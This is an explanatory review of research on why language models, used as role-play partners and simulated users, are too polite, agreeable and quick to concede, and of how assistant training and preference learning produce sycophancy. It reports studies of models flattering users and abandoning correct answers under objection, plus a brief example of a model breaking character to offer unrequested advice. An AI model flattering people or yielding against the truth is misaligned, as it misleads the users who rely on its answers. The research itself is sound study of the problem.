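# Why language models make soft opponents: sycophancy and agreeableness in adversarial role-play

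## What a realistic opponent has to do

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and produces a likely continuation. People use such programs to rehearse conversations they expect to go badly. The person speaks or types their own side, and the model plays the other character, called the *role-play partner*. The value of the rehearsal depends largely on whether this character makes the conversation hard in the same way the real one will be.

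People already rehearse this way on a large scale. *Conversation Coach* (Wu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice system from Amazon that more than 40,000 managers used over six months to practise difficult talks with employees. Employees in the lowest performance tiers made up 43.3% of the manager–employee pairs, nearly twice their usual share, so managers were picking the talks they expected to be worst. Other systems let people practise disputes with a boss or a customer. The one in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) lets them practise comforting someone whose parent has died. Some people interviewed for *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) wanted an AI that would challenge and frustrate them. They complained that the AI coach took no account of people who "panic, shut down, or freeze".

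Developers also build such characters to test other AI systems. A model that plays a customer, a client or another human is called a *simulated user*, and much of what researchers know about role-play partners comes from work on simulated users.

### How a model comes to play a part

Language models are usually trained in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, including quarrels and threats. In the second, developers train it further to be a helpful, polite and safe assistant. The result is called an *assistant-tuned model*. The familiar chat products run on these models, and most role-play partners are assistant-tuned models told to play a character.

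Before the conversation starts, the developer writes instructions describing the *persona*, the character the model is to play. The person practising normally does not see these instructions. In the system that Wu and colleagues built, the manager chooses one of three personality types for the employee (assertive, conflict-avoiding or analytical) and one of three reactions to criticism (defensive, withdrawn or distressed), which gives nine characters. An assertive, withdrawn employee might answer "Sure. Whatever you say", while an analytical, defensive one cites the guidelines. The instructions also limit each reply to one or two sentences and tell the model, "Do not break character under any circumstances."

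On each turn after that, the program sends the model the opening instructions and the conversation so far, the model generates one reply, and the person answers. In a plain set-up, nothing else carries the character from one reply to the next. If he gives way once, that becomes part of the text the model uses to generate his next line, and the description of him makes up a smaller share of that text with every exchange. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *persona drift* for the gradual loss of the assigned character over a conversation.

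*Fidelity* is how closely the played character matches its description, or real people of that kind. A character may match a crude description perfectly and still not resemble any real person.

Assistant tuning matters because an assistant and an opponent have nearly opposite jobs. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) points out that an assistant should adapt when the conversation changes course, whereas the human user needs "a certain stubbornness" about what they came for. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. Someone who had to ask should not then supply it. GPT-4o, instructed to play the user, stayed in the role in 39% of 2,000 trials and otherwise started answering. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on real users' messages stayed in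 the role in 94%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may do better, but slipping back into helping is still the failure to watch for.

### A brother asks for money

In an invented example, Ruth wants to practise telling her younger brother Colin that she will not lend him money again. She tells the model that he works for himself with a van, has borrowed from her twice and repaid part of one loan, needs 900 pounds for a repair by Friday, and thinks life has always been easier for her. He is not cruel. Ruth begins, "I'm not going to lend you money again, Colin. Not this time and not next time."

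A realistic Colin might say, "Right. So that's decided, is it? You know I can't work if the van's off the road. And I did pay you back in March." This is *pushback*, a turn that doubts, disputes or rejects what the other party said, or insists on the speaker's own position. The remark about March is half true, which leaves Ruth with an awkward choice between correcting it and being drawn into an argument about sums. Later Colin may go quiet, change the subject or ask for half the amount. All of these are *resistance*, which covers withholding and deflecting as well as openly opposing what the other party asks for. Here, Ruth is asking him to accept her answer.

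There are at least five ways to spoil the scene.

Colin can concede at once: "That's completely fair. I've leaned on you too much, and I'll sort it out myself." The rehearsal then ends after Ruth has said one sentence. Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023), who built *Rehearsal*, a system for practising conflict resolution, say plain prompting failed in large part because the models of the time "agree too quickly" with the user.

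He can also fail by objecting once, then reconciling when Ruth repeats herself: "You're right, and I'm glad we can talk like this. You matter more to me than the money." Ruth has offered nothing new to explain the change. This failure is harder to catch because his first reply would pass if judged alone.

Or he praises her: "It takes real courage to be this honest with me." He can do this while still asking for the money, so praise is listed separately. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes praise from agreement and finds that most excessive praise is for the quality of what the user has produced. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people rate conversations with chatbots, and the ratings likewise split into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. In Ruth's rehearsal, the praise is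 odd because it comes from the one person with a motive to deny that she is handling this well.

The fourth failure is aimless hostility rather than softness. Colin shouts that Ruth has always been selfish and that she can get out, and he shouts something similar whatever she answers. This makes him look difficult, but it wouldn't get him the 900 pounds he needs by Friday. A real man in a temper usually uses it to get what he wants, and picks the accusation most likely to make his sister waver.

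Finally, the model can *break character*, leaving the role of Colin to speak as an AI assistant. It may do this to refuse, to warn or to help, as in "Let's pause here. It sounds as though you're setting a healthy boundary. Would you like some tips on wording?" This would be right if Ruth were in real distress, but in an ordinary rehearsal it removes her opponent just when she needs him.

### Flattery, good manners and poor acting

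Some soft versions of Colin may not count as sycophantic. *Sycophancy* here means siding with or flattering the person in the conversation when truth or the assigned role calls for something else, but researchers do not use the word consistently. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of those experts, 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed far less about which behaviours qualify. Most of the papers study open agreement with a checkable claim. Among the ways a model can defer to the user as a person, the experts reliably recognised flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophancy, but not a softened tone or an avoided criticism. A Colin who keeps refusing to accept Ruth's answer, but more and more gently, might therefore pass many tests for sycophancy and still be poor practice.

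*Agreeableness* is a general manner of politeness, patience and cooperation, regardless of who is right. An agreeable Colin could say, "I'm sorry to ask again, I know it's a lot, but I do need it by Friday," and not change his position in ten turns. Ruth's brother may be like this. The sullen employee who says "Whatever you say" does the reverse, conceding in words without being warm or cooperative.

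Agreeableness and sycophancy do tend to occur together. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models rate 275 personas on an agreeableness questionnaire and then respond, in each persona, to 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and invites agreement. In nine of the models, the more agreeable personas agreed more often. But most of the models agreed less often in a persona than as plain assistants. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average rate of agreement fell from 36% to 5%. A persona can evidently make a model less compliant as well as more. The study sorted replies largely by keywords, and agreeing with an opinion is not always a mistake, so its figures are a better measure of compliance than of untruth.

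Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They retrained five models to write in a warmer style. Errors on factual questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points where the user had stated a wrong belief. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics held up, apart from one drop in the smallest model. So training a model to sound warmer can make it more sycophantic without reducing its general ability.

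The wording of a concession also does not reliably show the motive behind it. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed a model to play personas that agree out of warmth, for approval or to avoid conflict. An automatic judge that saw only the replies matched 57.8% of them to the right persona. They also warn that politeness and cooperation can look like sycophancy and still be useful, so a developer who removes every soft phrase may lose the Colin who is polite but holds his position, along with the one who gives in.

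A third possibility is that the model is bad at acting. It may forget the van, make Colin talk like a solicitor, or fail to think of an objection. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in arithmetic. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, the model might be siding with the user or might be unable to subtract, so the paper analyses only questions that the model answered correctly when no one had suggested an answer. To run a similar check on Colin, a tester could ask the model to write the whole quarrel as a script, with both parts. If Colin holds out in the script but gives in to a live user, the model can write a stubborn brother, and the problem is facing a real person. If he gives in both times, the test settles little, because the model's habits as an assistant may affect its fiction too.

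### Level and sensitivity

Toughness has two parts, so making Colin tougher overall is not enough. *Level* is how often a character resists overall, and *sensitivity* is how much that changes with what the other person says. Suppose Ruth rehearses many times, attacking in half of her turns ("You waste every penny") and in the other half acknowledging his trouble without giving way ("I know the van is how you earn, and I'll ring the garage with you about instalments"). Colin will have one rate of resistance after the attacks and another after the acknowledgements. The level is the average of the two rates, and the sensitivity is the difference between them. The figures below are invented.

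| Colin | Resists after an attack | Resists after an acknowledgement | Level | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 90% | 50% | 70% | 40 points |
| Always refuses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always gives in | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Resists at random | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The brother who always refuses and the brother who always gives in are both unrealistic because neither reacts to what Ruth says. She cannot learn from either of them that one way of saying no is better received than another. The random brother doesn't react to her either, but he objects exactly as often as a realistic brother would, so he would pass a test that counted only his total objections. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports a simulator that likewise failed to react to what was said. Real users of an AI assistant pushed back after 20.5% of the replies that challenged them and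 8.2% of those that endorsed them, while the simulator did so after 27.1% of both.

The opponent's reactions also have to go in the right direction, which depends on the character. Kindness from Ruth might calm one version of Colin, while another might take it as a sign that she is weakening and press harder.

Developers can write sensitivity into the opening instructions. In the prompt from *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026), the person the model plays "may calm down, stay tense, or escalate slightly" depending on the reply. Shaikh and colleagues set a stricter condition, in which their character agrees only after the learner has appealed several times to what each side needs, as Ruth does with the garage. The only way to tell whether a model follows such an instruction is to count how often it does.

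A real opponent can also end the conversation. Colin can say "Forget it" and hang up, and that risk is part of what makes the call hard. In an ordinary chat program the model replies to every message, so a character can leave only if the developer gives it a way to. Naous and colleagues gave several assistant-tuned models an end-of-conversation signal and compared when the models used it with when real people had stopped. The best of these models scored about 15 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false endings. The model they had trained specifically to simulate users scored 63.5.

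### Where the evidence comes from

One way to test a model's realism is to put it in the place of one party to a recorded conversation and count what it does differently from the real person. This tests fidelity most directly, but the recordings tend to be of people talking to assistants or service staff, seldom to family. In character benchmarks, a model plays many written personas, and judges, often other models, score how well it matches them. Wu and colleagues compared two versions of their system this way over 148 scenarios, asking among other things whether the employee challenged the feedback or passively accepted it. A benchmark can include characters whom no one has recorded, but the model is then checked against a description instead of a person.

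Studies of long dialogues test whether an opponent who starts well softens later. Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, with ratings after every four turns. Trials with learners test whether the practice helps. Shaikh and colleagues trained 40 people, either through practice or with a lecture on the same theory, and then put each of them into a live conflict with a person working for the researchers. The group that had practised handled it better, but they had also received feedback on every message, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the opponent.

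## How simulated people differ from real ones

Researchers have mostly compared how models and real people act as customers. A customer who wants a refund is a milder opponent than Colin, but he also meets obstacles and can lose patience.

### Politer customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 language models played customers of an airline or an online shop. The 165 tasks came from τ-bench, a standard test in which an AI service agent has to carry out a customer's request within company rules. Each person received a written goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The models received the same goals and chatted with the same agent.

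The comparison of simulated and real customers covered four dimensions: communication style (such as politeness and length), information pattern (how much customers disclose and how early), clarification (questions, doubts and challenges such as "are you sure?") and error reaction (emotional words, accusations and changes of approach).

GPT-4o played a more polite and wordy customer than people did. It used a word such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its turns, against 15.3% of human turns. Only 1.0% of its turns were three words or shorter, against 29.0% for people. It hedged in 14.6% of turns, twice the human rate. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". Given the same task, GPT-4o wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", and added that it did not remember the order number.

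The fourth dimension matters most for an opponent. When a conversation went badly, people made accusations, such as "This is ridiculous... why can't you just waive the fees". The models made fewer accusations and more often redirected the agent politely, with lines such as "On second thought, let me try giving you my email instead." GPT-4o changed its approach in this way in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. In one airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking, and the human customer answered "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right number, asked for help finding it and moved on to adding bags to another booking.

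As a result, the agent completed more tasks with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8%, than with human customers, at 63.6%. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. On an overall index of similarity to people, GPT-4o scored 71.2 out of 100 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. One group of humans compared with another scored 92.7.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the error-reaction figures come from matching words across all of a customer's turns, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The figures therefore show that simulated customers accuse less overall, but not how much either group's tone changes after an error.

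In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in politeness between simulated customers and people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant worked through four of 18 shopping tasks from the same benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o also played the simulated customer. Politeness markers appeared in 39.2% of simulated turns and 19.9% of human turns, and questions in 18.8% and 9.8%. No human group, by country, dialect or age, used politeness markers in more than 24.0% of turns. However, the simulated turns were about as long as the human ones, so wordiness is a less consistent fault than excessive politeness.

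When Seshadri and colleagues told a simulated customer to use polite expressions at most once or twice per conversation, it became a better stand-in for some groups of people and a worse one for others. The agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty, though some would probably have moved in any rerun. The gap between the agent's results with simulated and human customers, measured at each level of difficulty, shrank by roughly four to six percentage points for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English. It grew by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English and by one point for Nigerian participants.

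A longer instruction had equally mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Over 50 tasks, the share of its turns that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, still well above the 11% for people on those tasks. Expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13% of turns, compared with 6% for people, and emotional words became rarer instead of more common. Its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

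Studies of other kinds of simulated users also suggest that prompts have a limited effect on how they write. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model simulating a search system's user wrote 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for real users. The researchers tried several prompts, including one with examples of real, terse messages, but a program trained to tell simulated sessions from real ones still did so easily. Training on real conversations may work better. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) reports that very small models trained on real customers' chats imitated them well, while a prompted GPT-4o-mini scored very low on realism.

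### Real complaints and real refusals

The humans in the two customer-service experiments were also acting. Their goals were assigned, and none of them stood to lose money. Records of real customers avoid this problem.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, used three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform. In one task, they gave models a user's history and asked them to write that user's next message to customer service. Another model labelled each message as negative, neutral or positive. Real customers often expressed strong negative emotion, while the simulated messages clustered around neutral and positive, a pattern the researchers call a "utopian tendency".

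The difference was clearest when goods had not arrived or did not work. Real customers were direct and often confrontational, typically using words such as "Refund", "Fake", "Broken" and "Hurry up". The models used phrases such as "Could you", "I would like" and "May I ask". They hedged more, avoided blaming anyone and helped the other side save face. The researchers had removed hate speech and violent content from the real records before comparing them, so the customers may have been even harsher than the comparison shows.

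The models also made different people too similar. The researchers measured how often each user took actions such as liking, sharing or following, then compared the variation within one person's history with the variation between people. Real users differed from one another far more than any one of them varied over time. Among simulated users, the two kinds of variation were much closer in size. These figures describe clicks, not speech, but a developer who writes nine different employees may likewise find that the model plays them too much alike.

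Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, compared simulators with people deciding whether to spend their own money. The data are 2,790 chats between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Payment records confirm that the parent eventually paid in 793 of these chats. Chen took a sample of chats and stopped each at up to three points, about 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the parent's turns. At each point, a model received the parent's profile and the real conversation so far and wrote the parent's next message, so the real and simulated parents were responding to the same history.

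A judge model placed both messages on a five-step scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The simulator's error is the simulated parent's score minus the real parent's. Across 374 chats, the average error was +0.09 steps for parents who went on to pay and +0.40 for those who did not.

Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Parents considered buying in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked "How much?", and "No need" became "Tell me about it". Simulated parents kept talking where real ones had lost interest, but they were no more likely to be close to a purchase, which was the case in 4.3% of both real and simulated messages. The effect was strongest after a sales pitch, when 45.3% of real parents and 75.2%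 of simulated ones considered buying. A simulator from another company, DeepSeek, gave nearly the same result.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, perfunctory or impatient. The error for parents who never paid dropped to +0.10, but the error for parents who did pay went to −0.19, so the simulator was now too cold towards the sales agent when playing those who would pay. The difference between the two errors barely changed, from 0.304 to 0.285. Chen concludes that the model had learned to disengage but not which people should.

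That conclusion may be too harsh on the simulator. A parent may have decided to leave without the transcript showing it. A simulator working from the transcript alone could not tell whether it was playing someone who would leave or someone who would pay, so even perfectly realistic replies would look too keen beside the people who later left and too cold beside those who later paid. The error averaged over everyone is clearer evidence of softness. It was +0.24 of a step before the instruction and −0.04 after it, so one instruction corrected the overall level of resistance. In a rehearsal, the developer can also tell the model that this particular customer will not buy, though Chen did not test this.

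The study covers one service in one culture, where parents often refuse indirectly, and all the labels came from models. Labels from a different company's model showed a similar difference between buyers and non-buyers.

### Angry models that still settle

Models can also sound angrier than people. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) used a scripted dispute over a basketball jersey a buyer had ordered for a terminally ill nephew. The buyer says the seller sent the wrong one, and each has posted a hostile review of the other. The study compared 248 conversations between pairs of people with 250 conversations from each of four models, in which the model played both sides. The researchers gave the models personality profiles in the same proportions as among the human players.

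A program scored the anger in each turn from 0 to 1. The human conversations averaged 0.286, and every model scored higher, from about 0.47 for GPT-4.1 to about 0.65 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People also varied more than the models, ranging from mild to furious.

This anger did not predict whether the characters would refuse to settle. People walked away without a deal in 13% of disputes, GPT-4.1 in 22% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 53%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the angriest of the four, never walked away. In one of its conversations, the seller complains early on that the buyer called him a "LIAR AND A CROOK" and demands that the buyer remove the review. By the end, he agrees to apologise and the buyer thanks him for understanding.

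These conversations show that hostility and resistance do not always occur together, and that models differ widely in how readily they settle. Because each model was talking to a copy of itself, the conversations do not show how it would treat a person.

### Pushback at the wrong moments

Most of these comparisons measure the level of resistance. Xindi Huang's *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (November 2026) also measures sensitivity. Unlike the polite customers, which push back too little, its main simulator pushes back more than people do.

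Huang searched WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with AI assistants, using data from April 2023 to July 2025. The search looked for moments when a user had stated their own position and the assistant had either clearly challenged or explicitly endorsed it. The simulator received the conversation up to that moment and either wrote the user's next message or signaled that the user would not reply. In 1,777 conversations, both the real user and the simulator replied. A judge model then decided which replies counted as pushback, without knowing which came from real users.

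For each group, Huang subtracts the rate of pushback after endorsements from the rate after challenges:

Δ = P(pushback after a challenge) − P(pushback after an endorsement)

The *stance gap*, D, is the simulator's difference minus the real users' difference:

D = Δ(simulator) − Δ(real users)

For real users, Δ is 20.5% − 8.2%, or 12.3 percentage points. For the main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, it is 27.1% − 27.1%, or zero. D is therefore 0 − 0.123, or about −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to −0.08. A negative D means a challenge changes the simulator's behaviour less than it changes a real user's. A simulator that pushed back ten percentage points too often in both situations would still have a D of zero because the excess cancels out, so Huang also reports a *level gap*, the simulator's average rate of pushback minus the real users' average.

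| Simulator | After a challenge | After an endorsement | D | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −0.12 | +12.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −0.04 | +15.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +0.05 | +26.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +0.08 | +18.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −0.05 | −5.0 points |

Sol, the second GPT simulator, and the two larger Claude models came closer than Luna to real users in sensitivity, but were further off in how often they pushed back overall. Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after half of all challenges, while real users in the same conversations did so after 21.4%. Haiku 4.5 was the only simulator that pushed back less often than real users. Huang ran the Claude models on 200 conversations, too few to distinguish Haiku's sensitivity from Luna's or from that of real users.

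Luna's pushback did depend on whether the assistant's position was correct, as rated by a model. Huang had the model rate the assistant's objection if it had challenged the user, or the user's claim if the assistant had endorsed one.

| What the assistant did | Real users pushed back | Luna pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
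| Endorsed a correct claim | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect claim | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users reacted mainly when the assistant disagreed with them, while Luna reacted mainly to the assistant's errors, even when the assistant agreed with it. Luna pushed back at the same overall rate after a challenge as after agreement because two small differences roughly cancelled out. After a challenge, it pushed back slightly more when the assistant was right and slightly less when the assistant was wrong.

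In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, because crossing the edge takes forever and the hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the object cross. The real user then repeated the argument. Luna, playing that user, instead objected that the infinite time was only an artefact of the coordinate system, which contradicted the user's argument. Luna corrected the user's claim in ten of 20 conversations of this kind, and no real user did so.

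A simulated Colin who checked facts instead of holding a position might argue fiercely when Ruth got the date of a loan wrong, then give way when her reasons were good. The real Colin still needs 900 pounds by Friday, however good her reasons are.

Huang compares the pattern to the "curse of knowledge", people's difficulty ignoring what they know when they imagine someone who doesn't know it. To test this, Huang told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. D rose by 0.11, mostly because Luna corrected its own character less often. It still disputed 52.0% of incorrect challenges, down from 53.7%, so excess knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. Luna may also have improved only because the prompt told it what to react to. In another test, Huang showed Luna real users' replies to similar challenges and endorsements. Its overall rate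 of pushback moved closer to theirs, but it still pushed back about equally often after challenges and endorsements.

How insensitive Luna looks depends on what counts as pushback. Luna answered 21.2% of challenges by saying that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), compared with 5.7% for real users. Huang counted these replies separately. Another model read 40 of them and judged that about half insisted on the original request in different words. If between 30% and 50% of such replies are really pushback, D shrinks to between −0.08 and −0.05. If all of them are, D is +0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Luna may therefore be resisting some challenges by claiming to have been misunderstood, as an evasive person would.

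The judging is another weakness, because Sol labelled its own replies and those of Luna, a model from the same family, and no human checked the labels against Huang's definitions. On samples of 100 conversations, a Claude Opus 5.5 judge also found a negative D, but a Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge found a D of +0.02. The correctness ratings also came mainly from Sol, so "incorrect" partly means judged incorrect by a model from Luna's own family.

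All the conversations come from WildChat, and Huang chose unusually clear challenges. In a random sample of 50, real users pushed back only 8–10% of the time. A user risks nothing by arguing with an assistant about black holes, while Colin could lose his van and perhaps his sister's goodwill. The rates are unlikely to apply to a family quarrel, though the method would.

### Why one score is not enough

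"Too agreeable" fairly describes GPT-4o playing a customer and the simulated parents who kept asking about prices. It doesn't describe Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 playing users of an assistant, since both pushed back about twice as often as people after a challenge. These studies differ in their tasks and definitions of resistance as well as the age of the models, so they do not show that newer models are tougher in general. Developers have to test each model in the role it will play, and measure level and sensitivity separately.

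A single realism score can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) took a simulator that gives feedback on work such as web apps and broke it in ten ways, for instance by telling it to approve work that contained errors. They then checked whether existing measures of realism gave the broken versions lower scores. The behavioural index that Zhou, Sun and colleagues had built for customer service did not reliably detect any of the ten faults. One fault, cutting conversations short, improved some scores on the new measures that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues proposed, because the intact simulator talked for longer than real users and shorter conversations brought its averages closer to theirs.

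One of those new measures, *outcome sensitivity*, has the same structure as D. It takes the share of users' reactions that are negative after the agent makes an error, subtracts the share that are negative when there is no error, and compares the result for simulated and real users. A tester who had records of real people in similar arguments could make the same comparison for Colin.

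## Why assistant training pulls characters towards cooperation

Assistant-tuned models played the customers who apologised for the agent's mistakes and the parents who kept asking about prices. Researchers call the suspected cause *assistant bias*, a tendency to cooperate and work towards the goal of the task whatever role the instructions assign. The usual explanation is that people who rate answers prefer agreeable ones, so training makes the model agreeable, and it stays that way when it plays someone else.

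### From ratings to a habit

A *base model* has only been trained to predict text. A second stage of training turns it into an assistant, normally in two steps. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model on requests paired with good replies. In *preference training*, raters compare several replies to the same request and mark the better ones, and developers train the model to make replies of that kind more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict the raters' choices and then scores the assistant's replies during training.

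Early evidence was mixed on whether training with human feedback makes models sycophantic. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this, as recounted in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). A year later, Sharma and colleagues found that human raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness. This became the standard explanation for sycophancy. It seemed to fit OpenAI's withdrawal in April 2025 of a GPT-4o update that had become excessively flattering (described in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

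Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically how a slight preference can grow. A common type of reward model gives each reply y a score r(y), chosen so that

P(raters prefer y to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

In an idealised version of preference training, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r(y)), where r(y) is the reply's score and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

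Suppose, with invented figures, that a user states a mistaken belief and the model can only agree or correct it. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, agreement scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 3, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5³, or about 3.4, so a model that agreed in 20% of cases before training agrees in 46% afterwards. If raters prefer corrections, the same formula makes agreement rarer. If the model never agreed before training, its odds of agreeing stay at zero.

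The researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The mechanism is therefore real, but these reward models scored correction higher on most questions.

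It is less clear why raters would favour agreement. They may find it kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters working under the same conditions may develop the same bias, which would not show up in checks of whether they agree with one another.

### Which part of the training is responsible

A few developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, so outsiders can check when sycophancy appears. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three such families of models. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models reached at least 92% of the score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

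The supervised stage also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples. Some of the sets most strongly associated with sycophancy were persona-related, and their texts tended to describe named people and use words such as "pleased" and "glad". Such examples might teach a model to write cheerful characters, though Yang and colleagues did not test role-play. They also point out that other models wrote much of the supervised data, and that those models had been through preference training. Raters' preferences may therefore have entered the data indirectly.

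Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training in one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. They asked it factual questions, waited for a correct answer and objected with lines such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before preference training and 32% after.

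Training can produce this effect without any human preference for agreement. In about half of the preference data, the developers marked every answer from a large model as better and every answer from a very small one as worse. The preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. But the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged, and the trained model learned this difference even though hardly any of the examples showed a user objecting. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on this half, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time.

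In the test by Yang and colleagues that most resembles this one, preference training raised OLMo 3's rate of giving in by only 3.3 percentage points, from an already high 60.5%. Yang and colleagues used objections that grew stronger over several turns and cited supporting evidence, whereas Blank and colleagues used a single short objection. How much a training stage seems to matter can therefore depend on how strongly the tester objects.

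Yao and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by distinguishing between models being swayed by a claim placed before the question and models abandoning an answer after an objection. Across 13 versions of five models, every base model was already swayed by such claims, and more by a professor's than by an unreliable stranger's. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The assistant-tuned models dropped more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. When Colin gives in because Ruth has repeated herself, he is doing something closer to abandoning an answer after an objection.

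Even base models may not be free of assistant training. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved versions of 30 models. They showed each one a short moral story, wrote a verdict on the model's behalf, had the user disagree, and asked for a second verdict. In most of the models, the tendency to yield appeared before assistant training officially began, and later stages typically moved it up or down by 0.11 on a probability scale. In OLMo 3 7B, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after the developers added instruction-style material to the later part of the first stage of training. Models may also give up a verdict that someone else wrote more easily than one they reached themselves, which could explain why yielding appears earlier here than in the tests by Yao and colleagues.

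These studies suggest that training on assistant-style material makes models give way to objections. They don't suggest that raters alone are responsible, and the training stage with the largest effect differs from model to model.

### From the assistant to the character

In all of those tests, the model answered as an assistant. Researchers can check whether the habit carries over to other roles by comparing a base model with its assistant-tuned version when both stand in for a person.

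*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and assistant-tuned models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games, including bargaining over money and negotiating a price. Each model estimated how likely the person was to accept an offer, buy or cooperate. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The assistant-tuned models predicted better by about four to one in games played only once, and they also did better in the first round of the repeated games. They did worse in later rounds, when people reward good treatment and retaliate against bad.

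A quarrel between siblings has a long history, so Colin may have the same weakness. But the models in this study predicted choices rather than writing dialogue, and a count of wins does not show whether the assistant-tuned models erred by expecting too much cooperation.

The loss extends beyond games. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predicted 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Assistant-tuned models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, about 0.1 standard deviations, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

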